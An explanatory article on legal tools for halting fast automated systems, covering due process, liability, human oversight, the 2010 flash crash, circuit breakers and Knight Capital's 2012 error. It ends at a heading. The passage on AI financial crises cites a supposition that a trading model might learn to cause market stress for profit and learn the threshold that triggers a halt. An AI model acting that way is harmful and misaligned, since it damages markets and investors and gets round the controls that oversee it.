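# Legal Intervention in Fast-Moving Algorithmic Systems: Liability, Human Oversight and Emergency Powers

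## Why speed matters to the law, and how the law assigns blame

Governments and injured people use rules, orders and lawsuits to try to stop automated systems that are causing harm and to settle who pays for it. These systems trade on stock exchanges, drive cars, move money on blockchains (ledgers that many computers keep jointly) and update millions of office computers. The newest are AI agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction.

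Regulators and courts usually work in days, months or years, while a trading program can do damage in minutes. Harm grows especially fast in a cascade, a failure that spreads because each automated system reacts to the output of others. For example, one program sells, the price falls, and the next program sells because the price has fallen. Officials may hear of such a failure only once it is over. When a court later decides who is to blame, the people operating the systems may truthfully say that they had no time to intervene.

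### Time to stop

The time to stop runs from the first harm to an effective halt and has four parts. Detection lasts until someone notices a problem, and decision lasts from then until a person with the authority to halt the system chooses to do so. Delivery is the time the order takes to reach someone who can act on it. Execution is the time the halt itself takes, such as the time needed to cancel trading orders already sent or bring cars safely to the roadside. Because these times add up, a regulator who can sign an order in one minute gains little if the operator's night shift needs three hours to find an engineer with the right password.

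In a hypothetical case, a faulty program has already lost $1 million, and the loss doubles every five minutes, so that after *t* more minutes it is 2^(*t*/5) million dollars. The staff take three minutes to notice, four to decide, one to pass the order on and two to carry it out. They halt the program after ten minutes, at a loss of $4 million. If waiting for a lawyer's approval stretches the decision from four minutes to 54 and nothing else changes, they halt it after an hour, at a loss of about $4.1 billion. The formula becomes unrealistic over longer delays. After roughly two and a quarter hours it gives a loss of $100 trillion, close to a year's output of the entire world economy.

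Real losses level off when a firm runs out of cash or credit, trading partners stop dealing with it, low prices attract buyers, or a bad update has reached every computer that could receive it. A slightly better model therefore caps the loss and slows its growth as it nears the cap. With a cap of $500 million, the loss after *t* minutes, in millions of dollars, is 500 / (1 + 499 × 2^(−*t*/5)).

| Halt after | Loss with no ceiling | Loss with a $500 million ceiling |
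|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | $4 million | about $4 million |
| 1 hour | about $4.1 billion | about $446 million |
| 1 day | no meaningful figure | $500 million |

The ceiling makes almost no difference in the first ten minutes. By the end of the first hour, nearly 90% of the possible damage has happened, and an order that arrives the next morning comes too late to prevent any of it.

### The legal tools, from fastest to slowest

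Automatic rules are the quickest because their drafters have made the decision in advance. A circuit breaker, for instance, halts trading when a price crosses a fixed threshold, without anyone having to weigh the circumstances. But the drafters had to guess what trouble would look like. A kill switch, a technical means of halting a system at once, saves time only in execution, because a person still has to notice the problem and decide to use it.

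Regulators can also issue summary orders, which take effect without a prior hearing. Strip mining law offers a well-developed model. *West Virginia Code §22-3-16* lets a state inspector stop any portion of a surface mine on finding a condition that creates an imminent danger to public health or safety. The U.S. Code also provides for cessation orders, and the operator can object only afterwards. On review, the Secretary of the Interior must make findings of fact and then affirm, change or cancel the order in writing. An operator may ask for temporary relief, and the Secretary has five days to respond. When the Secretary missed that deadline in one dispute, a federal court in Virginia held that the mining company did not have to keep pursuing remedies inside the department, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985).

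A shutdown order, a legal command to halt or restrict a system, works only if someone can carry it out. A mine inspector can reach the machinery in person, but a software regulator may find that the servers are abroad or that the program has no operator.

A recall withdraws or repairs products that customers already have. It commonly takes weeks or months because the maker has to find the fault and then reach the owners. A remote software update can cut the second step to hours. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, sometimes before hearing the other side, so an urgent injunction may well take effect before a recall does. A longer-lasting injunction requires evidence and argument from both parties.

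Fines and damages suits arrive too late to stop harm as it happens, because an agency has to investigate before it fines and a damages suit can run for years. The Constitution Annotated's *Due Process Test in Mathews v. Eldridge* (2022), part of an official commentary on the US Constitution, quotes a 1982 Supreme Court opinion that described a tort suit, a claim for a civil wrong, as "apt to be a lengthy and speculative process". Fines and suits can improve safety only beforehand, by giving a company that expects to pay a reason to take care.

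### Acting first and hearing the objection later

The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments to the US Constitution forbid the federal and state governments to take a person's property without due process of law. Due process ordinarily requires notice and some kind of hearing before the loss. The exception is emergency power, the legal authority to act before the ordinary hearing or procedure, and one of the leading cases on it concerns the seizure of spoiled poultry.

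On October 2, 1906, health officials went to a cold-storage warehouse in Chicago and demanded 47 barrels of poultry, which they considered unfit to eat and intended to destroy under a city ordinance. The warehouse company refused because no court had found anything wrong with the poultry. It lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). The justices held that a hearing could come after the destruction because the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner. If the owner sued, the officials would win only if a jury found that the food had been unfit.

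The company reasonably argued that there was no emergency, since frozen poultry would keep for three months. The justices answered that somebody would have to guard the barrels in the meantime, that hearings can drag on, and that the guard might fail. They left it largely to the legislature to judge whether the danger justified skipping a prior hearing. The company's lawyer also complained that destroying the poultry would destroy the evidence. The burden of proof partly answers that complaint, since the officials lose if nobody can show what state the food was in.

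The officials had also shut the entire warehouse, which held on average about $2 million worth of goods, until the company gave in. The U.S. Supreme Court said this "would seem to have been arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point, so the Court did not decide it, but the difference between seizing the barrels and closing the warehouse matters for software too. An order against one faulty program resembles the seizure, while one that takes a whole company offline looks more like the closure. The ruling came 26 months after the inspectors' visit.

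The modern test comes from a quarrel over disability benefits, *Mathews v. Eldridge*, which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reprints. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled, and his payments stopped. He argued that he should have had a full hearing first. Two lower courts agreed with him and the Supreme Court did not. It told judges to weigh three things:

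- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of those safeguards.

The court held that a hearing after Eldridge's benefits were cut off, with back payment if he won, was enough. His benefits did not depend on financial need, the evidence was mostly routine medical reports, and he could read his file and respond in writing before the cut-off. Hearings on demand would also have been expensive. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the same court had required a hearing before officials cut off welfare, which people depend on for food and rent.

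Courts have since allowed summary action in a range of settings. In 1981 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the federal power to halt surface mining immediately, because such orders respond to situations that require swift action. The Constitution Annotated describes these situations as rare and extraordinary, and says the harm to the public must be imminent and the private interest less important. It also notes that in 1988 the Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a hearing and decision after regulators suspended an indicted bank official. Homes get stronger protection. Annenberg Classroom's *Notice And Hearing Required Before Home Is Seized* explains that a 1993 ruling requires a hearing before the government seizes a house, except in an emergency.

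Under the balancing test, the government's interest in stopping a runaway program quickly grows by the minute, but acting quickly also raises the risk of a mistake, because officials have the least evidence in the first minutes. Much also depends on whether money can make up for a wrong decision. A trading firm can calculate what it lost in an afternoon's shutdown, but a young company shut down for a month may have no customers left. These considerations favour narrow, short orders with a prompt review.

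The bargain of 1908 also assumed that the later lawsuit would be an effective remedy, which is less certain now. When Columbian Financial sued over the seizure of a bank without a prior hearing, the officials claimed qualified immunity before the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Qualified immunity protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. An official who succeeds with that defence does not have to prove to a jury that the emergency was real.

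### How courts divide the bill

An example from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) helps distinguish the main terms of liability. A robotic pet learns from experience that galloping saves battery power. It gallops through the apartment, collides with a small child and injures him.

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The parents might be negligent if they had seen the robot gallop and still left it alone with the child. Strict liability makes someone pay without proof of carelessness. Lawmakers and courts have traditionally reserved it for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries from defective products, often without proof of negligence.

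The claimant must also connect the defendant to the injury. Factual causation means that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or product. Legal causation requires a connection close enough to justify liability, which often depends on whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. Foreseeability is open to dispute when a machine learns its own behavior, because the maker can argue that nobody could have predicted the gallop, while the family can argue that anyone could have predicted a collision.

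When several parties contributed to an injury, apportionment divides responsibility among them, usually by percentage. Joint and several liability lets the victim recover the whole loss from any one responsible party, which may then claim from the others. Suppose the injury costs $100,000, and a court assigns 70 percent to the robot's maker and 30 percent to the company that supplied its learning software. Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the full $100,000 from the maker, which then has to pursue the supplier for $30,000 and bears the loss if the supplier is bankrupt and cannot pay.

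### The responsibility gap

Matthias used the robot to make a more troubling argument about responsibility. On this account, people are responsible only for what they control, which means they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it as directed accepts responsibility. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement breaks down when a machine keeps learning after delivery. The operator did not choose the machine's action, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because it depended on experience the machine gathered later. The manufacturer also cannot promise to remove every error, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines,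 which he thought unrealistic, or accept a class of harms for which it cannot justly hold anyone responsible.

Delay alone can have the same effect. In another example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars by radio. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody would blame the technician, and society absorbs the loss through taxes and insurance, as it does with other accidents. Someone watching a program that completes thousands of trades before a warning light comes on is in much the same position.

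The Irish Times (2023) quoted the philosopher John Danaher, who called the article "an obscure article in an obscure journal", and reported that the spread of ChatGPT and similar tools had turned its question into a lively debate.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson used the phrase "problem of many hands" for cases where so many people contribute to an outcome that no single contribution seems to deserve the blame. The problem arises even where every machine is predictable. For example, one company trains a model, a second builds a product on it, a third puts the product to use, and an employee of the third approves a setting without reading it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* similarly observes that the more complex a system is, the harder it becomes to say who is responsible when it fails. The problem of many hands calls for different evidence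 from Matthias's cases, in which nobody had enough control. Here control was divided among several people and companies, and a court with good records may be able to work out who controlled what.

Lawyers can reply to both that liability does not require a controlling mind. Strict liability and product liability let an injured person recover without finding one, and joint and several liability means the victim does not have to work out how much each party contributed. Matthias mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is in law, though he accepted that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warning of its dangers. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) accepts that there are limits to predicting what learning robots will do, and treats assigning responsibility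 as a policy matter that people can shape with those limits in view.

The reply settles who pays but does less to prevent harm. A legislature can make a company pay for harm it had no means of stopping, and the company may respond by buying insurance instead of improving its off switch. Compensation also does not satisfy people who want to know who did wrong.

### Approving an action and watching a system

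Governments often try to restore control by requiring human oversight, in which a person is supposed to watch an automated system and correct or stop it. The term covers two different jobs. The person may have to approve each action, in which case the system does nothing until they respond, or may only monitor the system, which keeps acting unless they step in.

Requiring approval for each action removes the need to stop the machine in time, but slows it to human speed. If a program proposes 1,000 actions a minute and each takes ten seconds to check, it needs 167 people checking without a break. Matthias saw this difficulty in a system for diagnosing lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. An expert could verify every result, but if such experts were available, nobody would need the machine. Companies under this pressure tend to let approval become little more than a click. Monitoring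 keeps the machine fast, but all four parts of the time to stop apply again, beginning with detection.

People in both jobs are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But a court deciding liability can fairly expect different things of them. Someone who approved a harmful action had a chance to refuse it, provided there was time to understand it. A monitor can fairly be held liable only for what a reasonably alert person would have noticed and could still have stopped.

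### Failures that nobody has planned for

Most of these tools work best against trouble that somebody expects. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) argues that AI regulation neglects trouble that nobody expects. "Black swan" is the writer Nassim Taleb's term for an event that is rare, has an extreme impact and looks predictable only in hindsight. Kolt has in mind AI systems that manipulate public information on a large scale, destabilise political institutions or malfunction while running critical infrastructure.

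Kolt argues that a company that builds an AI system has limited reason to pay for safeguards against harms that spread thinly across society, because it does not bear them itself. Lawmakers might correct this, but in Kolt's view they concentrate on immediate harms such as biased lending, as in the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal. Harms are also hard to predict because AI improves in jumps. Larger models trained on more data became able to translate or to answer bar exam questions, and Kolt expects harms to appear just as suddenly. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", which has five principles: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and a recalibration of risk.

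The point about incentives is stronger than the black swan label, and the law of damages supports it. A suit needs a claimant with a provable loss, and a million people who are each slightly worse informed do not have one. Even where losses are provable, a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The black swan label is more doubtful. Kolt includes the COVID-19 pandemic among the examples but acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb objects to calling it a black swan. The label matters because it affects the remedy. If experts foresee a type of failure, a legislature can write the automatic rule or stop order in advance. If they do not, it can only give an official general authority to act and require that the system have a working off switch.

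## The 2010 stock market crash and automatic trading halts

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), a futures exchange, already had a rule for halting trading automatically, and that day the rule stopped trading in one contract for five seconds. Almost ten years later, a court sentenced the man whom prosecutors blamed for helping to start the crash.

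### The flash crash, minute by minute

The collapse, now known as the flash crash, began with the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 at the time. Two federal agencies investigated: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the share markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures. Their staff published a joint report that September. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote its main findings in *The Flash Crash*, and Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) give more precise timings in a paper also titled *The Flash Crash*.

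| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A fund company's program starts selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| about 2:42 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to less than 1% of the morning's level, and the CME's safeguard pauses the E-mini |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:49 | Accenture shares, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade for one cent |
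| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |
| After the close | The exchanges agree to cancel the most extreme trades |

Markets were already nervous that day about Greek government debt. The seller, the fund company Waddell & Reed, wanted protection against a fall in the price of shares it owned. Its program was set to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought some of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. According to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds before the pause but ended up holding only about 200 more.

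The resale by fast traders mattered because the selling program based its sales on recent trading volume. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, a program set to sell 9% of that volume sells 900 in the next. If fast traders trade the same contracts among themselves until volume reaches 20,000, the program sells 1,800, even though no new buyer has appeared. By 2:45 p.m., the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

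The fall spread to shares because other traders bought cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares. Many trading firms had set their systems to pause when prices moved too fast. Each pause protected the firm, but together the pauses took buyers out of the market when sellers needed them.

The CME's safeguard, Stop Logic, pauses trading if a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. A stop order is an instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next order. In the half second before the pause, the price fell 12.75 points, the last six of them in five milliseconds, which was too fast for any human supervisor to act. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The exchange then set a new price by auction, as it does at the start of each day.

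The joint report credited the pause with the recovery, but Aldrich and colleagues were less sure. They found that reports of trades in SPY, a fund that follows the same index, had been reaching the market increasingly late since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, shortly after the pause, the data feed began to label those trades as late, and prices recovered straight away. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The researchers called this evidence preliminary and said the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient.

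The pause covered only the E-mini. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some of its shares, but orders could go to other trading venues. Accenture fell to one cent because market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell, had to quote prices at all times and had met this duty with token quotes far from the market price. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

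The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, which settled without a lawsuit who bore the largest losses. But they chose the 60% threshold after the crash. Someone who sold a $100 share for $39 got the share back, while someone who sold for $41 took a $59 loss. The joint report also concluded that uncertainty about cancellations can discourage buyers. A firm that buys at the bottom and resells at a profit may find that the exchange has cancelled only its purchase.

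### What the high-frequency traders did

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including the account on each side. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day while holding little as intermediaries, and the 16 busiest intermediaries as high-frequency traders. They then compared second-by-second changes in the high-frequency traders' holdings with changes in the price, to see whether the relationship on the three ordinary days still held during the crash.

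High-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern on May 6. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts over the four days studied, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Slower market makers did change theirs, and some who had traded earlier in the week did not trade on May 6.

The finding that high-frequency traders did not suddenly change their behaviour does not mean they were harmless. Shortly before the pause, as the price fell further, they sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. On ordinary days, they also tended to buy the last contracts on offer just before the price rose. A program can deepen a panic by following the same rule it follows in calm markets, and a regulator looking for unusual behaviour by these traders would have found little. The study and the official account are not fully independent of each other, because two of the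 study's four authors had been full-time CFTC employees and the joint report drew partly on an early version of their work.

### The prosecution of Navinder Sarao

Navinder Sarao traded E-minis from a bedroom in his parents' house in London, regularly placing orders worth tens of millions of dollars. He also practised spoofing, placing orders he intended to cancel so that other traders would misjudge supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program typically placed four to six very large sell orders a few price steps above the best offer. The program moved these orders with the market so that almost nobody could trade with them. On May 6 it changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded.

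British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, and he spent four months in a London jail. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and a court ordered him to pay a civil penalty of $25.7 million and give up $12.9 million in gains. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that a judge in Chicago sentenced him in January 2020 to a year's home detention, with credit for what prosecutors called "extraordinary cooperation" in other cases. A probation officer warned at the hearing that US authorities might be unable to enforce the detention in Britain.

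Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash. His orders made up 20% to 29% of the sell side of the order book, the list of orders waiting to trade, and the CFTC argued that this imbalance left few buyers in the market. But his program cancelled its orders at 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall, so at most they had weakened the market beforehand. He also manipulated the price on at least 11 other days without causing a crash.

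Aldrich and colleagues tested the government's theory with the full order book and found that large sell orders far from the current price, like Sarao's, had little or no effect on later prices. They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and concluded that the Waddell & Reed sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it. They also argued that Sarao could not have foreseen the crash, even if it would not have happened without him. However, they could not rule out that some programs searched deep in the order book for warning signs and withdrew from the market when they detected his orders.

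No court had to decide whether Sarao's spoofing caused the crash, because he pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, and neither offence requires proof of a crash. If investors had sued him for their losses that afternoon, they would have had to prove factual causation and probably foreseeability, and the order-book evidence would have made both hard to prove. The prosecution did have a practical effect on the market, but it came late. Sarao admitted that he kept spoofing until April 17, 2015, a few days before his arrest.

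### The present rules for shares

US exchanges already had a market-wide circuit breaker in 2010, but the crash did not trigger it. The breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which lost a little over 9%, and after 2:30 p.m. even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. Within five weeks of the crash, the SEC approved trading pauses for individual shares on a trial basis, and in May 2012 it approved a rewrite of both systems.

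The market-wide rule now works from the previous day's close of the S&P 500. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, on the SEC's website for investors, sets out three thresholds. If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, they work as follows today:

| Fall | Index level | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | 15-minute halt if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 5,220 | Another 15-minute halt if before 3:25 p.m. |
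| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day, at any hour |

At its low on May 6, 2010, the S&P 500 was down more than 8%, so the current rule would have halted the market shortly before it turned. It is hard to say whether that would have helped. A 15-minute halt would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture shares, but it would also have frozen prices near their low for longer than the E-mini took to recover. The exchanges must send the SEC an analysis and recommendations within six months of any market-wide halt.

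Individual shares have price bands, under a scheme called Limit Up-Limit Down. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the formula:

price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

The price bands are set a fixed percentage above and below a reference price, which is the average trade price over the previous five minutes. The percentage is 5% for larger companies' shares above $3 and 10% for most other shares above that price. If a large company's share has a reference price of $25, for example, nobody may trade it below $23.75 or above $26.25.

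Suppose selling pushes the best offer down to $23.75. A 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take the shares on offer, or the sellers cancel, trading continues. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. If the price falls more slowly, the bands move down with it. The system updates the reference price whenever the five-minute average has changed by at least 1%, though no more than once every 30 seconds, so once the average reaches $24, the bands are at $22.80 and $25.20. The rule therefore slows a fall but sets no minimum price. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands for this share widen from 5% to 10% either side of the reference price.

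In 2025 prices touched a band and started the countdown 97,195 times, and 10,763 of these countdowns led to pauses, up from 8,787 pauses in 2024. The low proportion suggests that most sudden gaps in a share's price close in seconds if trading outside the band is impossible. The LULD Plan Operating Committee concluded that the bands needed no adjustment, though its members are the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, which run the scheme. One weakness is that no countdown starts if the best bid falls below the lower band while the best offer stays inside the bands, even though buyers and sellers cannot meet. By the committee's own figures, this happened more than a million times in 2025, and some shares stayed that way for much of the day.

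Several exchanges have permission to trade shares 23 hours a day, five days a week, which is longer than the existing rules cover. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approves price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., with a planned start on December 6, 2026. The overnight bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last sale by 7:45 p.m. If a share closes at $50 and drops to $46 by 7:45, the lower band is $36.80 (20% below $46) and the upper band is $60 (20% above $50).

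These bands stay fixed all night, and reaching one does not trigger a pause. An official at the exchange may declare a halt, which then lasts for the rest of the session. Stopping trading therefore again takes as long as a person needs to decide, at an hour when few people are watching. The SEC reasoned that a halted share should reopen when more traders are active, and it treats the arrangement as a first phase while the exchanges gather evidence. Neither set of bands applies between 4 a.m. and the 9:30 a.m. opening, when many companies publish their results.

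Price bands also do not prevent a firm from ruining itself by trading at prices within them, so the firm still needs its own controls. The bands apply only in the regulated market. Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common trading halt, and forced sales on them closed out roughly $19 billion of positions in October 2025.

### Emergency orders under section 12(k)

Officials have time to decide how to respond when a crisis lasts for days. Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC suspend trading in a single security for up to ten business days without a prior hearing. The SEC can also halt all trading on an exchange for up to 90 days, provided the President does not disapprove. In an emergency, which includes sudden and excessive price swings that threaten fair and orderly markets, the SEC may alter or suspend its market rules. Such an order lasts up to ten business days,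 or up to 30 calendar days in total with extensions.

The Act gives officials more protection than Chicago's food inspectors had in 1908, when their defence depended on the poultry actually being unfit. A court reviewing a section 12(k) order looks at the information the SEC had when it issued the order, and may not suspend the order unless it finds, after a hearing, that the SEC acted arbitrarily or unlawfully. The time limits are the main restraint on the SEC. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not keep renewing a ten-day suspension on the same facts, as it had done for more than a year with one company's shares.

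The SEC's best-known emergency order, issued on September 18, 2008, three days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, banned short selling, a way of betting on a fall in price, in the shares of 799 financial companies. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, said at the end of that year that on balance the commission would not do it again. On May 6, 2010, the steep fall lasted less than four minutes, which would have given the commissioners hardly enough time to gather on a telephone call.

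### Halts that made matters worse

Automatic halts avoid that delay, but they act just as fast when their thresholds are badly set. On August 24, 2015, after heavy falls in China, US markets opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses that day in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three each. Exchange-traded funds fell sharply. One of the largest, which tracks the S&P 500, briefly traded about 26% below its previous close, while the index itself was never much more than 5% down.

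A fund's price normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many shares had not opened or were in a pause, so traders could neither value a fund reliably nor protect themselves by selling the shares it held. They pulled back from trading, the fund's price fell to the limit of its own band, and trading in the fund paused too. Several rule changes followed, including changes to how the system sets the day's first reference price and how shares reopen after a pause.

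Futures exchanges coordinate related contracts more closely. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a safeguard that, when it pauses a future, also pauses the options that depend on it. The options stay paused for a few seconds after the future resumes, so options traders have a fresh futures price to work from. Shares and funds are harder to coordinate because a single fund may hold hundreds of different stocks, each with its own price bands.

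China had a worse experience with market-wide trading halts. A rule introduced on January 1, 2016 halted trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first trading day. On January 7 it fell 5% within 15 minutes of the opening and reached 7% almost as soon as trading resumed, so the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. Regulators withdrew the rule that evening, after four trading days.

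The obvious fault in China's breaker was the gap of only two percentage points between the first halt and the second, which closed the market for the day. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell that day had a strong reason to do so before the second locked them in overnight. The US thresholds leave six points between the first halt and the second, and neither closes the market for the day. Selling pressure in China also came from a weakening currency and from investors' expectation that large shareholders would sell when a temporary ban on such sales ran out on January 8.

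Economists call a rush to trade before a halt the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing, derives it from a mathematical model. In the model, optimistic investors who have borrowed to buy shares cannot reduce their holdings during a halt, so they sell as the threshold approaches. Pessimists then set the price, which makes the halt more likely. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019), by Nikolaus Hautsch and Akos Horvath, examines actual pauses on the Nasdaq exchange and finds that the existence of the rule changed how people traded before a pause. Pauses helped the market find a price, but volatility and trading costs rose afterwards.

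The US market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, each time at the 7% threshold. The index did not reach the next threshold, 13%, on any of those days. A working group of the exchanges judged that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were again reviewing their own rule, and nobody can observe how those four days would have gone without it. The episode does show that a halt does not always push prices to the next threshold, which weakens the case against circuit breakers in general more than the case against China's.

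### AI and the speed of financial crises

The programs of 2010 mostly followed fixed rules. Jon Danielsson, of the London School of Economics, and Andreas Uthemann, of the Bank of Canada, argue in *AI financial crises* (2024) and related work that AI will make crises more severe and faster, with events that once took days or weeks perhaps taking minutes or hours. Banks normally pursue profit, but under stress they try to survive, and must choose whether to stay in the market or sell assets and hoard cash. AI systems will make that choice quickly, and those with similar training and data will tend to choose alike. As a result, Danielsson and Uthemann expect fewer small disturbances but larger rare ones.

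A hypothetical case shows how suddenly banks can switch from staying to running. Two banks hold the same bonds. If both stay, each keeps $100 million. If only one runs, it gets $90 million and the other gets $60 million. If both run, each gets $75 million. A bank that thinks the other will stay with probability *p* expects 60 + 40*p* from staying and 75 + 15*p* from running, in millions of dollars. Staying is better only if *p* is above 0.6. A rumour that lowers both banks' estimates from 0.65 to 0.55 makes both run, although nothing about the bonds has changed. Human traders might take a day to revise their estimates and act on them, while two AI systems reading the same news might take seconds.

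Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that central banks must arrange their response beforehand. They propose that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them to private firms' systems to test how those systems would react to stress, and set up lending that starts automatically under stated conditions. In the example, suppose the central bank guarantees that a bank which stays will end up with at least $80 million. Staying is then worth 80 + 20*p, which beats running at every value of *p*, so neither bank runs and the central bank lends nothing. The guarantee works only if both banks know of it before they choose, so it has to be settled in advance.

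Central bankers have good reasons to prefer discretion. A bank that can count on $80 million has less reason to avoid risky bonds. Firms may also trade around a published trigger, as they do around a price band, and some might try to set it off. An automatic lender also can't easily determine within minutes whether a borrower is short of cash or bankrupt. Limits on the amount and strict collateral would reduce these dangers but would also make the guarantee less convincing.

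The link to AI is weaker than the case for speed. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, using phones and ordinary banking software. Fast machines can also end a crisis quickly, as in 2010, when buyers returned within minutes. However, simulations by Aldrich and colleagues suggest that crashes become more likely as fast traders who take up others' orders increase relative to investors who care what a company is worth. Cheap AI could well push markets in that direction.

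In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and sell together under stress. It also raised the possibility that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it. A circuit breaker would offer limited protection against such a model, which could also learn the threshold that triggers a halt.

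## Knight Capital and Citigroup: trading errors that staff did not stop in time

The later trading errors at Knight Capital and Citigroup are simpler than the flash crash, which involved thousands of traders and whose cause researchers still dispute. In each error, a single firm sent every faulty order and had staff who could have stopped the trading. Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. On May 2, 2022, Citigroup's London broker took 14 minutes to cancel a mistaken sale and had sold $1.4 billion of European shares by then.

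### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new scheme for small investors' orders that morning, and Knight had written code for its router so that its customers could take part. The router was a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the router still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped once the order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without testing whether Power Peg still worked. The 2012 code reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when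 copying the new code, and Knight did not require a second person to check.

When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders long after customers had received their shares. From 212 customer orders, the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

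Knight had a chance to prevent this. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 automated emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the 9:30 opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, raised no alarm and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly trace them.

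Technicians searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers as well.

Senior staff saw the problem almost at once, so Knight lost most of its time deciding how to respond. Staff could have disconnected the router without understanding the fault, but Knight had given its technicians no guidance on when to do so. Some reluctance is understandable in a firm that size, because disconnecting the router would also have held up customers' genuine orders, but the delay cost Knight an average of $10 million a minute.

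### Citigroup, May 2, 2022

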